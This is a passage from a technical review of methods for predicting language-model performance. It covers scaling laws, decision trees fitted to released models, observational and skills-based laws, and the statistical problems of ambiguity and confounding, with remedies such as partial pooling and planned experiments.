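For *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu and colleagues built a database of 92 open models from 2019 to 2024, with 11 million to 110 billion parameters. All of them are base models, which have had no training after pre-training, and all are decoder-only transformers, the usual design for generating text. The team left out mixture-of-experts models. From papers and model pages they recorded two kinds of feature, and they added a third by experiment:

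- **Architecture:** the number of parameters, the width, the number of attention heads, the input length, the batch size, and the types of position encoding, normalisation, attention and activation function.
- **Data:** the number of tokens and the percentages of web pages, code, books, reference works, academic writing and English text.
- **Output:** measurements of the text that each model writes without a prompt.

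They then collected scores on 12 benchmarks. A Kaplan-style law in N and D explained 85% of the variation in scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, but only 29% on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions.

A power law cannot include a feature such as the type of normalisation, so the team used boosted decision trees. A decision tree sorts the models into groups using yes-or-no questions, such as whether N exceeds 7 billion, and predicts a score for each group. Boosting adds 50 or 100 small trees one after another, each fitted to the errors that remain after the earlier ones.

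To test the trees, the team split the models at random into three groups, fitted the trees to two groups and predicted the third, then rotated the groups. They chose settings such as tree depth by cross-validating again within the fitting groups. The first version of the trees used only N and D. To build the second, the team added whichever feature lowered the error most, and repeated this until no feature helped. They compared the two versions over 50 random seeds.

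The extra features lowered the error on every benchmark. The table gives average errors in percentage points for a selection. (For MathQA, the error is in the Brier score times 100. That score measures the squared gap between the model's probabilities and the right answer.)

| Benchmark | Always guess the median | Linear in log N and log D | Trees, N and D only | Trees, selected features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
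| Lambada | 16.89 | 9.60 | 9.51 | 6.85 |
| TruthfulQA | 3.72 | 3.40 | 2.75 | 2.29 |
| GSM8K | 15.65 | 11.03 | 6.04 | 5.10 |
| HumanEval | 11.79 | 8.61 | 8.08 | 6.93 |
| MMLU, five examples | 12.25 | 8.39 | 3.97 | 3.54 |
| MathQA | 7.57 | 3.89 | 2.83 | 2.75 |

The gain over N and D alone ranged from 3% for MathQA to 28% for Lambada, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. On some benchmarks, however, the type of formula mattered more than the extra features. On GSM8K, switching from a linear formula to trees removed 5 points of error, while adding the features removed less than 1. Comparing trees that use every feature with a simple formula in N and D would wrongly attribute both gains to the features. Liu's team avoided this mistake by using trees both with and without the extra features.

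Their gains may still be somewhat too high. They chose the features by prediction error on the same 92 models and describe no models set aside for the final comparison. Random splits can also put one of two nearly identical models in the training set and the other in the test set, which makes the second easy to predict. The versions of Pythia trained with and without duplicate text are one such pair. The entire gain on Lambada comes from adding two features, the percentage of code and whether parts of each layer run in parallel. Pythia and a few related families use the parallel design, so this feature may improve predictions by identifying the family rather than because the design affects scores.

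### Inferring undisclosed training data

Few developers release their full training corpus, and many describe it only vaguely. Liu's team tried to recover each corpus's composition from text the model generates. Training pushes a model's probabilities towards the frequencies in its training text, so the generated text should contain roughly the same mix of web pages, code and books.

The team prompted each model with only the start-of-document marker and sampled 5,000 to 10,000 texts. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then sorted the texts by type. On 258 real documents, its labels matched a human annotator's 86% of the time.

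To check the method, the team used models trained on three open datasets, whose true composition they could measure. Each type's share of the training data correlated with its share of the output at 0.92 for web pages, 0.83 for reference works, 0.82 for academic writing, 0.68 for code and 0.37 for books. The method therefore looks promising for web pages and poor for books, but each correlation is based on only three true mixtures, however many models share them, so a fourth dataset could change the figures a lot. Liu's team treated the results as extra features and did not use them to fill in missing percentages.

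Some of these features helped predict scores. Models with more web-like output tended to do worse on TruthfulQA. Those that used many question words did better on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, and on Winogrande, which tests common sense. The question words probably come from synthetic training text in question-and-answer form, since recent models trained on such text, including Microsoft's Phi, use them often.

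### How much code to train on

After model size and token count, the percentage of code was one of the most influential features. Liu's team measured influence with Shapley values, as Ho's team had. Above roughly 20–25% code, the predicted score rose on HumanEval, a programming test, and fell on language tests such as Lambada. The team concluded that 15–25% code gives a reasonable balance and that about 8% is best for language tests alone.

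They then trained new models with 460 million parameters to test this. Each run stopped after 10 billion tokens, a tenth of the way through its learning-rate schedule. Models this small answer few questions correctly, so the team measured the loss on the correct answers.

| Share of code | HumanEval | Lambada | Winogrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.533 | 3.406 | 3.944 |
| 20% | 1.350 | 3.419 | 3.989 |
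| 25% | 1.331 | 3.426 | 3.966 |
| 30% | 1.331 | 3.426 | 3.967 |

Going from 10% to 20% code clearly improved programming performance, but going beyond 25% didn't help further. It's less certain that more code hurt language performance, because the loss on Lambada rose by only 0.02 over the whole range, and with one run per mixture, much of that could be chance. No mixture had less than 10% code, so we can't tell from these runs whether 8% is the best share for language.

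A second set of runs tested the link between web text and TruthfulQA. Accuracy fell from 28.9% with 30% web text to 28.0% with 90%, a difference of about seven questions out of 817. The loss-based measure was best at 50% web text, which doesn't fit the predicted trend. These runs give little support to the claim about web text, although a controlled test did support the claim that code helps with programming.

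### The check for publication bias

Developers are more likely to release a model that does well, so a database of released models may make the designs in it look better than they are. Liu's team acknowledged that they can't correct for unreleased models. Instead, they checked whether their noisiest estimates were also the largest, a common sign of selective reporting in medicine.

For each of six benchmark settings, they estimated how much better models with a given design did than the others, controlling for N and D. They then regressed the six effects on their standard errors (or on the squares of these):

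effect = c₀ + c₁ × standard error

The constant c₀ estimates the effect that a perfectly precise measurement would show. It was 1.5 percentage points for rotary position encoding, 2.3 for a simplified normalisation called RMSNorm and 3.4 for grouped-query attention, which saves memory by sharing some calculations between attention heads. The 95% interval for grouped-query attention is 0.6 to 6.3.

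The test suits medical trials better than this database. Medical journals may reject a small trial with a dull result, which leaves a gap among the noisy estimates. Here the six estimates come from largely the same models, and the selection happens when developers decide which models to release. If only the best models with rotary encoding were released, all six estimates would be too high together, and the regression could miss the bias. The test also covers only architecture, although the study's main findings concern data.

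### What the trees cannot do

Decision trees interpolate rather than extrapolate, because a tree predicts the same score for every model that reaches the same leaf. A model ten times larger than any in the database therefore gets much the same prediction as the largest one there. Liu's team give the usable range as about 10 million to 100 billion parameters and 50 billion to 3 trillion tokens, though they have few models above 50 billion parameters.

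Their findings are also observational. Popular designs and data mixtures change together over time, which confounds their effects. The database includes the batch size but not the learning rate, and little else about the optimiser, so a badly tuned model looks like one with a bad design or bad data.

### A few abilities behind many scores

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) used this pattern to fit one scaling law to many model families without knowing their training recipes. They collected the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on eight benchmarks and applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that capture most of the variation. One component captured nearly 80% of the variation, and three captured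 about 97%.

They interpret the three components as general ability, reasoning and programming. If S is the list of a model's values on them, the law has two parts:

S = θ_f·log C + ν_f

x = w·S + c

The constants θ_f and ν_f are specific to the family f and determine how efficiently it turns compute into ability. The weights w and the constant c are specific to the task and are the same for every family. Applying the S-shaped curve to x gives the predicted score. Within each family, general ability rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute (R² above 0.9).

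The law also lets us compare families in a common unit: the compute that a Llama-2 model, from Meta's 2023 family, would need to reach the same x. Most families lie close to a common trend, but Phi seems to need far less compute than the others. Ruan's team suggests that this is partly because Phi's total leaves out the compute other models used to write some of its training text.

To test the law, they fitted it to the 47 models with no more compute than the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 and predicted the scores of the 30 larger ones. Even on tasks where ability had seemed to appear suddenly, such as multiplying two-digit numbers, the law predicted scores much better than compute did. A fit to weaker models also predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent, a system that carries out tasks over many steps. The team preregistered their formulas in May 2024. By September they had tested them on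 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1, and the forecasts held up well.

These forecasts start from a model's scores on standard benchmarks, so the model must already exist. The method is useful for predicting scores on a new test or the benefit of a prompting technique, but Ruan's team say it doesn't apply directly to pre-training choices. It can show that one model family is more efficient than another, but not why. It also assumes that all models in a family are equally efficient and that no benchmark questions leaked into the training text.

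Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, objects that the main component is largely a stand-in for model size. In an analysis of 19 reasoning tasks, this component captured at least 73% of the variation in scores, and parameter count explained about half of the variation in the component. Still, Ruan's components predicted the better models' scores on a withheld task more accurately than size alone, with an average squared error of 1.47 compared with 3.56. Kearns's own method, which separates size from ability, reduced the error to 1.16, but its improvement over Ruan's components was not statistically significant.

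### Forecasting a large model from a small one

Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, wanted to forecast models that don't exist yet. Ruan's law can't easily do this, because it needs θ_f and ν_f for the new family, and estimating both takes at least two of its models. *Sloth* (short for "skills scaling laws") lets families differ only in a constant. For family f and skill k,

skill = a_fk + p_k·log N + q_k·log D + r_k·log N·log D

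All families share the slopes p, q and r. The constant a_fk absorbs everything else about the family, including the quality of its data. As in Ruan's law, weighted sums of the skills give the ability x for each benchmark. The forecast then takes three steps:

1. Fit the shared slopes and the weights to the scores of other families.
2. Test one small model of the new family and use its scores to estimate the family's constants.
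3. Put the N and D of the planned model into the formula.

Subtracting the small model's skill from the large model's cancels the family's constant, so the predicted gain from scale is the same for every family, much as in the method of borrowing constants for pooled losses.

*Sloth* fitted its law to 30 model families and 12 benchmarks. Given only the smallest model of a family, it often predicted the larger ones' scores better than the alternatives, including a single curve in compute for all families. For some benchmarks it did nearly as well without the family constant. It also predicted how well the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 would complete code.

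In the version with three skills, the skill the team call reasoning depends mainly on the number of parameters, while knowledge depends strongly on both parameters and tokens. The third, instruction following, depends heavily on instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to do as users ask. These names are interpretations, because many combinations of skills fit the scores equally well and the team chose the one that was easiest to interpret. With four skills, instruction following no longer stood out in the same way.

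The formula can also be used to split a compute budget between parameters and tokens, but the result can differ greatly from that of controlled experiments. For instruction following at 10^21 operations, the formula gives 160 million parameters and 1.04 trillion tokens, or 6,500 tokens per parameter. The refit of Hoffmann's law gives about 20 tokens per parameter for the lowest loss. The different targets, instruction following and loss, could explain part of the gap. But many developers train every size in a family on the same number of tokens, which leaves little evidence about the separate effect of D. The best split is also the same for every family because the family's constant doesn't interact with N or D, so *Sloth* can't detect a dataset that changes the best split.

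*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a scaling law that accounts for both differences between model families and shared abilities. The law is meant to provide the statistical guarantees that earlier laws of this kind lack.

### Differences that a family constant hides

A constant for each family works only if its models are about equally efficient. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, looked at differences between and within developers, using 809 models and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They fitted

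log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79·log₁₀ C + period + developer + remainder

where the odds are the score divided by one minus the score. Compute explained 32% of the variation and the developer about 14%. To express a developer's advantage d as a multiple of compute, take 10^(d/0.79). On this scale, Microsoft was about 60 times as efficient as small developers, and DeepSeek 2.3 times.

Dividing by 0.79 magnifies small errors. For a model that scores 50%, an error of 2.5 points changes the log-odds by 0.1, which corresponds to a third more compute. Microsoft's figure may also reflect uncounted compute used to generate Phi's synthetic text. Even so, the variation within developers is hard to dismiss, because after adjusting for compute, period and developer, the model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as the one at the 10th. The regression contains no features of the training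 recipe, so the paper's suggested causes, such as fine-tuning or specialisation, are guesses.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues estimate what the best recipes achieve, which avoids the question of causes. For each amount of pre-training compute, they fitted the score that 98% of models do not exceed, including models trained further after pre-training. At 10^24 operations, this ceiling was 54% on a set of hard maths problems and 83% on a test of following instructions. They fitted the curve to one period and tested it on the next. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models under the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of 98%, but the ceiling for maths kept rising. Most of the periods lasted only three months, so the stability on the other tasks may not last for years.

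### Forecasting the rest of a training run

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* pools scores from throughout training and makes no assumption about the shape of the curve. The team trained a small neural network on 144 public runs from DataDecide, which combine six model sizes with 24 datasets. Each run has accuracies on 66 tasks at many checkpoints. The network receives three inputs:

- the accuracies measured so far
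- the amount of compute between measurements
- the probabilities that the current model gives to 256,000 individual tokens of test text

It then predicts the accuracy at a later point, with a range. In tests, it forecast the rest of a new run from the first 20%. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, against 3.56 for logistic laws, which fit a separate S-shaped curve from loss to accuracy for each task.

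The tests included a model that mixes attention with recurrent layers, and models with up to 12 billion parameters, although the largest in the training data had 1 billion. The logistic laws' error was about four times as large on these models as on new seeds of models in the training data. The network also predicted results on 13 tasks left out of its training, and did so more accurately than logistic curves fitted to those tasks. Its ranges were nearly calibrated, with 77.6% of the results falling inside an interval meant to contain 80%.

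The network kept about 90% of its improvement over the logistic laws when the team removed the token probabilities and left only the accuracies. It predicts from the run's own early scores, while the logistic laws use the loss instead. An existing network trained on artificial learning curves also received early scores but did only about as well as the logistic laws, so training on real language-model runs seems to matter too.

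The forecasts are accurate enough to help a developer decide which of two runs to stop early, though the developer has to start both first. Given the first fifth of each run, the network predicted which would finish better 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the logistic laws.

### Choosing a method

| Method | What it needs | What it can forecast | What it can explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees (Liu) | N, D and a description of the recipe | A new model within the range of the database | Which recorded features go with higher scores |
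| Observational scaling laws (Ruan) | The model's scores on standard benchmarks | Its scores on other tasks | Which abilities a task draws on, and which families use compute efficiently |
| *Sloth* | N, D and usually one small model of the family | A larger model that nobody has trained | How each skill depends on N and D |
| Neural network | The first part of a training run | The rest of that run | Very little about the recipe |

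A few early scores reflect the combined effect of data, architecture and tuning, so the neural network and *Sloth* can predict well without separating these factors, but this makes them less useful for explaining results. A developer who wants to know, before training anything, whether to add more code has to use a method like Liu's, which leaves the causes uncertain, and then test the answer in controlled runs. Liu's database can't support this approach for a new training objective, because it contains only decoder-only models and has no field for the objective.

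## Separating factors that vary together

Ambiguity and confounding both make it hard to use a pool of runs to support a claim such as "better data raises β". The fit is ambiguous when several combinations of constants give nearly the same losses. This can happen even when all the runs share a single recipe, and researchers can reduce it by choosing N and D well. Confounding arises because newer models tend to have better data, newer architectures and more tokens together. Confounding between parts of the recipe remains until someone varies those parts separately.

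### Different constants, nearly the same losses

A parameter term A/N^α with A = 400 and α = 0.34 has almost the same value at 1 billion parameters, about 0.35, as one with A = 175 and α = 0.30. At 300 million parameters the two terms are 0.525 and 0.501, and at 3 billion they are 0.240 and 0.251. Over this tenfold range they differ by at most 0.025, or 1% of a loss of 2.5. That is less than the 3.5% difference between seeds that Choshen and colleagues cite as an upper limit. But it is about three times the more typical seed variation of 0.008, so a careful experiment might detect it.

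The difference almost disappears if E can change too. With A = 198, α = 0.30 and E lower by 0.047, the second law stays within 0.005 of the first over the whole range. Videau and colleagues report the same difficulty in real fits, where they found E especially hard to estimate because the other constants can shift to offset a change in it.

Both laws give the same compute budget at which 1 billion parameters is the best size. With β = 0.28, the best size grows as C^0.452 under the first law and as C^0.483 under the second. At a million times that budget, the best size is 513 billion parameters under the first law and 788 billion under the second, about 1.5 times as many. If the first law is right, using the second to choose the size would raise the loss by less than 0.001. But the two laws' predicted losses for the 513-billion-parameter model differ by about 0.03. Ambiguous constants therefore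 harm long-range forecasts and explanations more than they harm the choice of model size.

The trade-off also produces a recognisable pattern across fits. If the runs mainly determine the value T of the parameter term at some typical size N₀, then A = T·N₀^α, and so

ln A = ln T + α·ln N₀

Choshen's team found that, across their model families, the logarithm of A falls on a straight line when plotted against α, as does the logarithm of B against β. The main exceptions were T5-Pile and four families trained on repeated text, for which B and β followed a different line. Three combinations of the five constants explained 99.49% of the variation between families.

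Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers*, showed that separate fits can be misleading. They trained models of 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters with five optimisers and fitted the two-input law separately to each optimiser's runs. The table gives three of the fits and the loss each predicts for a model with 500 million parameters trained on 50 billion tokens.

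| Optimiser | A | α | B | β | E | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 4,966 | 0.49 | 1,084 | 0.38 | 2.11 | 2.47 |
| Muon | 1,148 | 0.40 | 110 | 0.27 | 1.90 | 2.42 |
| Scion | 449 | 0.34 | 58 | 0.24 | 1.80 | 2.45 |

Going by its exponents, AdamW benefits most from scale, but its limiting loss, E, is the worst. The predicted losses differ by only 0.05, and when the team refitted the law leaving out one run at a time, the estimate of A for AdamW had a standard deviation of 4,612, almost as large as the estimate itself.

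Researchers can make such comparisons more reliable by writing the parameter term A/N^α as T·(N₀/N)^α, with N₀ in the middle of the tested range. T is the most that adding parameters could reduce the loss of a model of size N₀. The runs determine T much better than they determine A, provided that E is also well determined.

### Does data quality change the exponents?

Ardalani and colleagues concluded that it does, from separate fits to their 23 datasets. The rank correlation between A and α was 0.88 for the filtered datasets and 0.93 for the synthetic ones. The correlation between B and β was 0.96 and 0.97, respectively. Ambiguous fits could produce such correlations even if every dataset had the same exponents, but so could real differences between datasets.

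To examine the problem, the team fitted the law to increasingly large subsets of the runs in an appendix, resampling each subset 150 times. When the test text resembled the training text, the estimate of E fell to zero unless the subset included models of at least 2 billion parameters and runs of at least 5 billion tokens. For models trained on filtered web text and tested on mathematics, the estimate of E fell to zero in every subset, and α was unstable in 67 of the 100 subsets. The shape of the formula was a much smaller problem. A flexible model of the remaining errors added less than 1% to the uncertainty of predictions, while uncertainty about the constants typically added 16% to 20%.

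The differences between datasets remained in the fits that pulled E towards a preset value, so the collapse of E is less likely to have caused them. These fits don't remove the trade-off between A and α, however, and the preset value differs between datasets because it depends on how far the training text is from the test text. A more direct check would compare the size of each whole term at a typical N and D. The averaged constants in the paper's figures are unsuitable for this check because they imply unrealistically high losses.

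By contrast, Liu and Gore (2026) argue in *Neural Scaling Universality* that the exponents for N and D are both close to 1/3 for all current language models, and that data and architecture change only the coefficients. In their theory, the 1/3 for data comes from softmax, the function that turns a network's scores into probabilities. The exponent for N follows from two further claims, that the loss due to limited width falls as 1/width and the loss due to limited depth falls as 1/depth. Liu and Gore excluded some of Hoffmann's short runs, and a law with these fixed exponents fits the remaining runs well. But this evidence is also ambiguous, because a law with a slightly wrong exponent can fit well too.

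If they are right, effective tokens are a sound measure of data quality, and only the coefficients remain to be estimated accurately. Accuracy still matters for planning because, with both exponents at 1/3, the best number of tokens per parameter is (B/A)³, so a 10% error in B/A changes the recommendation by about a third.

Evidence on optimisers is also divided. Ramani and Jain (2026), in *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, measured the exponent for N in random-feature regression, a simplified problem that theorists use to study scaling. Optimisers that rescale the gradient by an estimate of the loss surface's shape gave consistently larger exponents. Whether this carries over to large language models is unknown. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys published exponents and cites a comparison in which the better optimiser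 shifted the curve but left its slope almost unchanged, with exponents for compute between 0.049 and 0.051.

### Runs with a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters

The choice of runs can create ambiguity by itself. Suppose a researcher trains every model on k tokens per parameter, so that D = kN, and the two exponents are equal. The law becomes

L = E + (A + B/k^α)/N^α

and the runs determine only the sum in the bracket. For example, let α = β = 0.35 and k = 20. Then A = 400 with B = 1,000 and A = 600 with B = 429 give the same loss at every model size. Yet the first pair implies that the best ratio is 14 tokens per parameter, and the second implies 0.4. No number of further runs at 20 tokens per parameter could settle the matter.

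Real exponents are rarely equal, but they are often close enough for the problem to persist. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, derived a test that a researcher can apply before training anything. For a set of planned ratios k, with equal numbers of runs at each, it requires

variance of k^−β ≥ (1 + mean of k^−2β)²/100

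With β = 0.28, ratios of 20 and 400 pass because their variance of 0.0151 exceeds the threshold of 0.0123. Ratios of 20 and 100 fail because their variance of 0.0061 is below the threshold of 0.0128. The formula is an approximation, so the team also recommend an exact calculation for the planned model sizes. In one of their examples, ratios of 20 and 100 pass the exact calculation.

Kricheli's team applied the test to 24 published studies, and 11 passed. Hoffmann's runs passed easily, as did the archive of Choshen's team. DataDecide failed because it used 100 tokens per parameter throughout. Its forecasts stayed at that ratio, so they didn't need separate values for A and B, but nobody can use those runs to divide a dataset's effect between the two terms. Most of the other failures were mild. Passing the test doesn't guarantee accurate constants.

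The team also trained about 1,900 models of 5 to 77 million parameters. They compared runs at twelve ratios between 1 and 5 with a grid that crossed ten model sizes with twelve dataset sizes. Laws fitted to the grid predicted held-out losses better in 97.3% of comparisons. On Wikipedia text, the best model size grew as C^0.36 in the fit to one set of runs and as C^0.68 in the fit to the other. The grid's estimate may not be right, since its fit put E at zero. When the team drew similar subsets from ten public collections of runs, grids gave better predictions only about half the time. Wide coverage is needed to separate N from D, but its benefit for predicting losses may depend on the models and ratios.

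The same thing happens to any two inputs that a researcher always changes together. Liu and Gore note that in Farseer, a large public set of models, width grows in exact proportion to depth. Researchers can use those runs to study what happens as models grow, but not to work out how much of the gain comes from width.

### When a factor is missing from the fit

Confounding can give a precise but wrong answer. A hypothetical example uses the data term from the 2024 refit of Hoffmann's law, with B = 2,085 and β = 0.366, and assumes that a token of newer text is worth two tokens of older text (q = 2). In this example, an older generation of models trained on 0.1 trillion tokens and a newer one on 1 trillion.

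| Generation | Tokens | q | Data term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 0.1 trillion | 1 | 0.196 |
| Newer | 1 trillion | 2 | 0.066 |

A researcher who records D but not q sees the data term fall threefold for a tenfold increase in tokens and estimates β as 0.476. This is omitted-variable bias. In general,

fitted effect = true effect + effect of the missing factor × its change per unit of the included factor

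Log q rises by 0.301 for each unit rise in log D, and q has the same effect as D, so the fitted value is 0.366 + 0.366 × 0.301 = 0.476. Adding a thousand more models that follow the same pattern would only make the researcher more confident in the wrong number. One model trained on 1 trillion tokens of the older text would expose the error, because its data term would be 0.085 instead of the predicted 0.066.

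Recording every factor doesn't help separate their effects if the factors always change together. Suppose the newer models have both better data and a better architecture, and the two improvements together double the value of each token. The doubling could come entirely from the data, entirely from the architecture, or equally from both, and all three explanations fit the runs exactly. If the factors are strongly but not perfectly correlated, a fit can separate them, but it needs more runs. With a correlation of 0.95 between two factors, researchers need about ten times as many runs to estimate each effect as precisely as they could with uncorrelated factors, and with a correlation of 0.99 they need about fifty times as many.

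Released models come close to this situation, as Liu and colleagues warn. The main remedies differ in what they can separate:

| Remedy | What it separates | What stays combined |
|---|---|---|
| Partial pooling | The typical effects of N and D from differences between families | Data, architecture and tuning, unless they vary separately across families |
| Comparisons within a family | N and D from the recipe, and from each other if both vary freely | Everything the family has in common |
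| Shared reference runs | Datasets from architecture, tokenizer and training settings | The various properties of each dataset |
| Planned variation | Every factor that the researchers vary independently | Factors that they hold fixed or change together |

### Partial pooling

*On the hierarchical Bayesian modelling of frequency response functions* (2023), a paper on monitoring engineering structures, describes three broad ways to analyse data from several groups. Complete pooling treats all the data as coming from one source. With no pooling, each group gets a separate fit. Partial pooling gives each group its own constants but assumes that they come from a shared distribution, which the fit estimates from all the groups at once.

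For run i in model family f, a partially pooled scaling law could be

L_fi = E_f + T_f·(N₀/N_fi)^α_f + U_f·(D₀/D_fi)^β_f + noise

α_f ~ Normal(μ_α, τ_α²) and β_f ~ Normal(μ_β, τ_β²)

with similar distributions for the logarithms of E_f, T_f and U_f. Here T_f and U_f are the family's parameter and data terms at a typical size N₀ and token count D₀. The mean μ_α is the exponent of a typical family, and τ_α measures how much families differ. If τ_α is zero, all families share one exponent, as in the law fitted by Ho's team. If it is very large, the result is a separate fit for each family.

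In a simple case, the estimate for one family is a weighted average of its own fit and the overall mean:

α_f = w·(own estimate) + (1 − w)·μ_α, with w = τ_α²/(τ_α² + s_f²)

where s_f is the standard error of the family's own estimate. Suppose the mean exponent is 0.34, families differ with a standard deviation of 0.04, and one family's own runs give 0.44. If that estimate has a standard error of 0.08, w is 0.2 and the pooled estimate is 0.36. If the standard error is only 0.02, w is 0.8 and the pooled estimate is 0.42. A surprising exponent therefore survives only if the family's runs support it well. *An Introduction to Inductive Statistical Inference* (2018) notes the price of this shrinkage: the law fits each group's existing data slightly worse, in return for more reliable predictions of new data.

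*INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) applies partial pooling to language models' benchmark answers rather than their losses. Its regression gives each model family its own starting level and slope on the logarithm of model size, and allows for differences between languages and between questions. Without these terms, the regression would treat related answers as independent, and its intervals would be too narrow.

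Partial pooling cannot supply information that a model family's runs lack. *Identifiability of Neologism Dynamics from Aggregate Corpus Counts* (2026), a simulation study of how new words spread, tested the common claim that pooling solves this problem. In 40 simulated groups, it compared a model fitted to eight words at once with the same model fitted to one of them. It concludes that pooling is suited to estimating the dynamics that words share, not the underlying rates of any single word. By analogy, if a family trained all its models at one ratio of tokens to parameters, its pooled exponents will mostly reflect the average of the other families' exponents.

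Researchers can add features of the recipe to the model above, for example by letting the typical value of U_f depend on a measure of data quality. Each family then counts as roughly one observation, however many checkpoints it has, so forty families provide about forty observations for estimating the effects of data, architecture, objective and tuning. If these factors changed together, their effects remain confounded. The model also assumes that a family's constants are unrelated to its choice of N and D. Whitfill's objection to estimates of algorithmic progress applies here, because laboratories with better recipes may choose different amounts of data.

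Volkova's team used a simpler compromise. They fitted all five constants to the AdamW runs, then described each other optimiser with two multipliers:

L = E + A/(ρ_N·N)^α + B/(ρ_D·D)^β

For Muon and SOAP, ρ_N was close to 1, while ρ_D ranged from 1.4 to 2.6, so these optimisers acted mainly like extra data. The team then fitted both kinds of law to models below 1 billion parameters and used them to predict the losses of models with 1.5 billion. Sharing the constants more than halved the average squared error. In one of the two model families, however, the shared law's errors on the other optimisers were 18 to 20 times as large as on AdamW, which suggests that the optimisers don't share all five constants exactly.

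### Comparisons within a family

Models in one family share their data, architecture and tokenizer, so differences between their losses can't come from those factors. A pooled fit that gives every family its own constant, as *Sloth* does, estimates the effects of N and D only from differences within families. This removes the bias in the example above, because the fit no longer compares older models with newer ones.

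The method works only for inputs that vary within families, and the number of training tokens often doesn't. Checkpoints from earlier in training can provide that variation, although the learning rate is higher at those points than at the end of a run. Settings that developers adjust for each model size, such as the learning rate, remain confounded with N.

Researchers cannot measure the effect of data or architecture by comparing models within a family, because the models share both. To measure either effect, they need two families that differ in only one respect, such as the Pythia models trained with and without duplicate text. Few such pairs exist, and each shows the effect of only one difference.

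### Shared reference runs

A set of public runs with one recipe and many datasets can serve as a common standard. In *open-sci-ref 0.01*, Nezhurina, Franke and colleagues (2025) trained models with 0.13, 0.4, 1.3 and 1.7 billion parameters on eight datasets, for up to 300 billion tokens and in some cases 1 trillion. They kept the architecture, tokenizer and tuning procedure the same, so differences between the datasets' results come from the text, apart from random variation. The ranking of the best datasets was stable across model sizes, with Nemotron-CC-HQ first, followed by DCLM and FineWeb-Edu. They also released the checkpoints and logs.

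The team checked their recipe against models that Hugging Face had trained on two of the same datasets. The table gives average scores on eight benchmarks for models with 1.7 billion parameters. Hugging Face trained its models on 350 billion tokens, while the team trained theirs on 300 billion.

| Recipe | C4 | FineWeb-Edu | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 50.6% | 54.1% | 3.5 points |
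| open-sci-ref | 54.8% | 54.9% | 0.1 points |

With one recipe FineWeb-Edu looks clearly better than C4, and with the other the two are equal. Each score comes from one run, so chance may explain part of this. But if the pattern is real, the benefit of a dataset depends on the recipe, and there is no single "data quality" value to estimate from a pool that mixes recipes. Comparing models from different groups can also hide the effects of dataset and recipe. Hugging Face's FineWeb-Edu model and the new C4 model differ by less than 1 point, so a pool containing only those two would show neither effect.

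The reference runs can help correct for such differences. If a group trains one of the reference models with its own code, the gap between its result and the published one estimates the effect of everything else the group does differently. A pooled fit can then use that gap to adjust the group's other runs. This works only if the gap is similar for other datasets and sizes, which the table gives some reason to doubt.

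Even in a clean comparison of datasets, a difference in scores can have several causes. After 1 trillion tokens, the model trained on Nemotron-CC-HQ averaged 66% on eleven benchmarks and the one trained on DCLM 57%. Two tests, MMLU and a set of common-sense questions, account for most of the gap. Without them, the averages are 68% and 65%. Nemotron-CC-HQ contains many synthetic texts that resemble instructions, and Nezhurina's team think these teach models to handle multiple-choice questions. Part of the gap may therefore come from the model's familiarity with the test format.

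The team acknowledge that the runs are too sparse to fit a full scaling law to each dataset. They also tuned the settings at 1.3 billion parameters and used them for every size. The rules for the best learning rate imply that the smallest models needed a higher one, so their losses may be too high and the benefit of size may look too large. Nezhurina's team warn against reading much into slopes for this reason. But the collection is easy to extend because the runs use a constant learning rate followed by a short cooldown. Other groups can start a cooldown from any saved checkpoint and add new values of D with little extra compute.

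### Planned variation

The most reliable way to separate factors is to vary them independently. With an old and a new version of the dataset, architecture and optimiser, there are eight possible recipes. If the effects simply add up, four are enough:

| Recipe | Dataset | Architecture | Optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | old | old | new |
| 2 | new | old | old |
| 3 | old | new | old |
| 4 | new | new | new |

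The average loss of recipes 2 and 4 minus that of recipes 1 and 3 gives the effect of the dataset. Each side of this comparison contains both architectures and both optimisers once, so their effects cancel. However, if the new dataset and the new architecture work especially well together, that extra benefit would look like an effect of the optimiser. Gundlach's team found that changes to a recipe saved much less compute together than their separate savings implied, so such interactions are likely, and running all eight recipes is safer.

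To learn whether a factor changes a coefficient or an exponent, researchers also need to vary N and D within each recipe. Kricheli's team show that three model sizes at each of two ratios of tokens to parameters are just enough to determine all five constants in principle. Eight recipes would therefore need 48 runs. At a given model size, a run with 400 tokens per parameter takes 20 times as much compute as one with 20, so most of the compute would go to the longer runs. Sharing the exponents between recipes would reduce the number of runs, but it would assume that the recipe doesn't change the exponents, which is one of the main things researchers want to test.

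Planned experiments can still vary two factors together. Volkova's team tested their optimisers on two architectures to show that the results didn't depend on architecture or data. But they trained all the OLMo-style models on one dataset, ClimbMix, and all the LLaMA-style models on another, FineWeb. Training on one token with Muon was equivalent to training on 2.08 tokens with AdamW in the first group and 1.41 in the second, and it's impossible to tell from these runs whether the architecture or the dataset caused the difference. Training each architecture on both datasets would have separated the two effects.

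QualityPajama has a similar limit, because Ardalani's team applied most of their filters in sequence. They measured the effect of removing duplicates on text that had already passed three other filters, but not on raw text. Testing every combination of those four steps would take 16 datasets, or about 1,600 runs at the team's rate of roughly 100 models per dataset.

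## The training objective, and predicting one that has not been scaled

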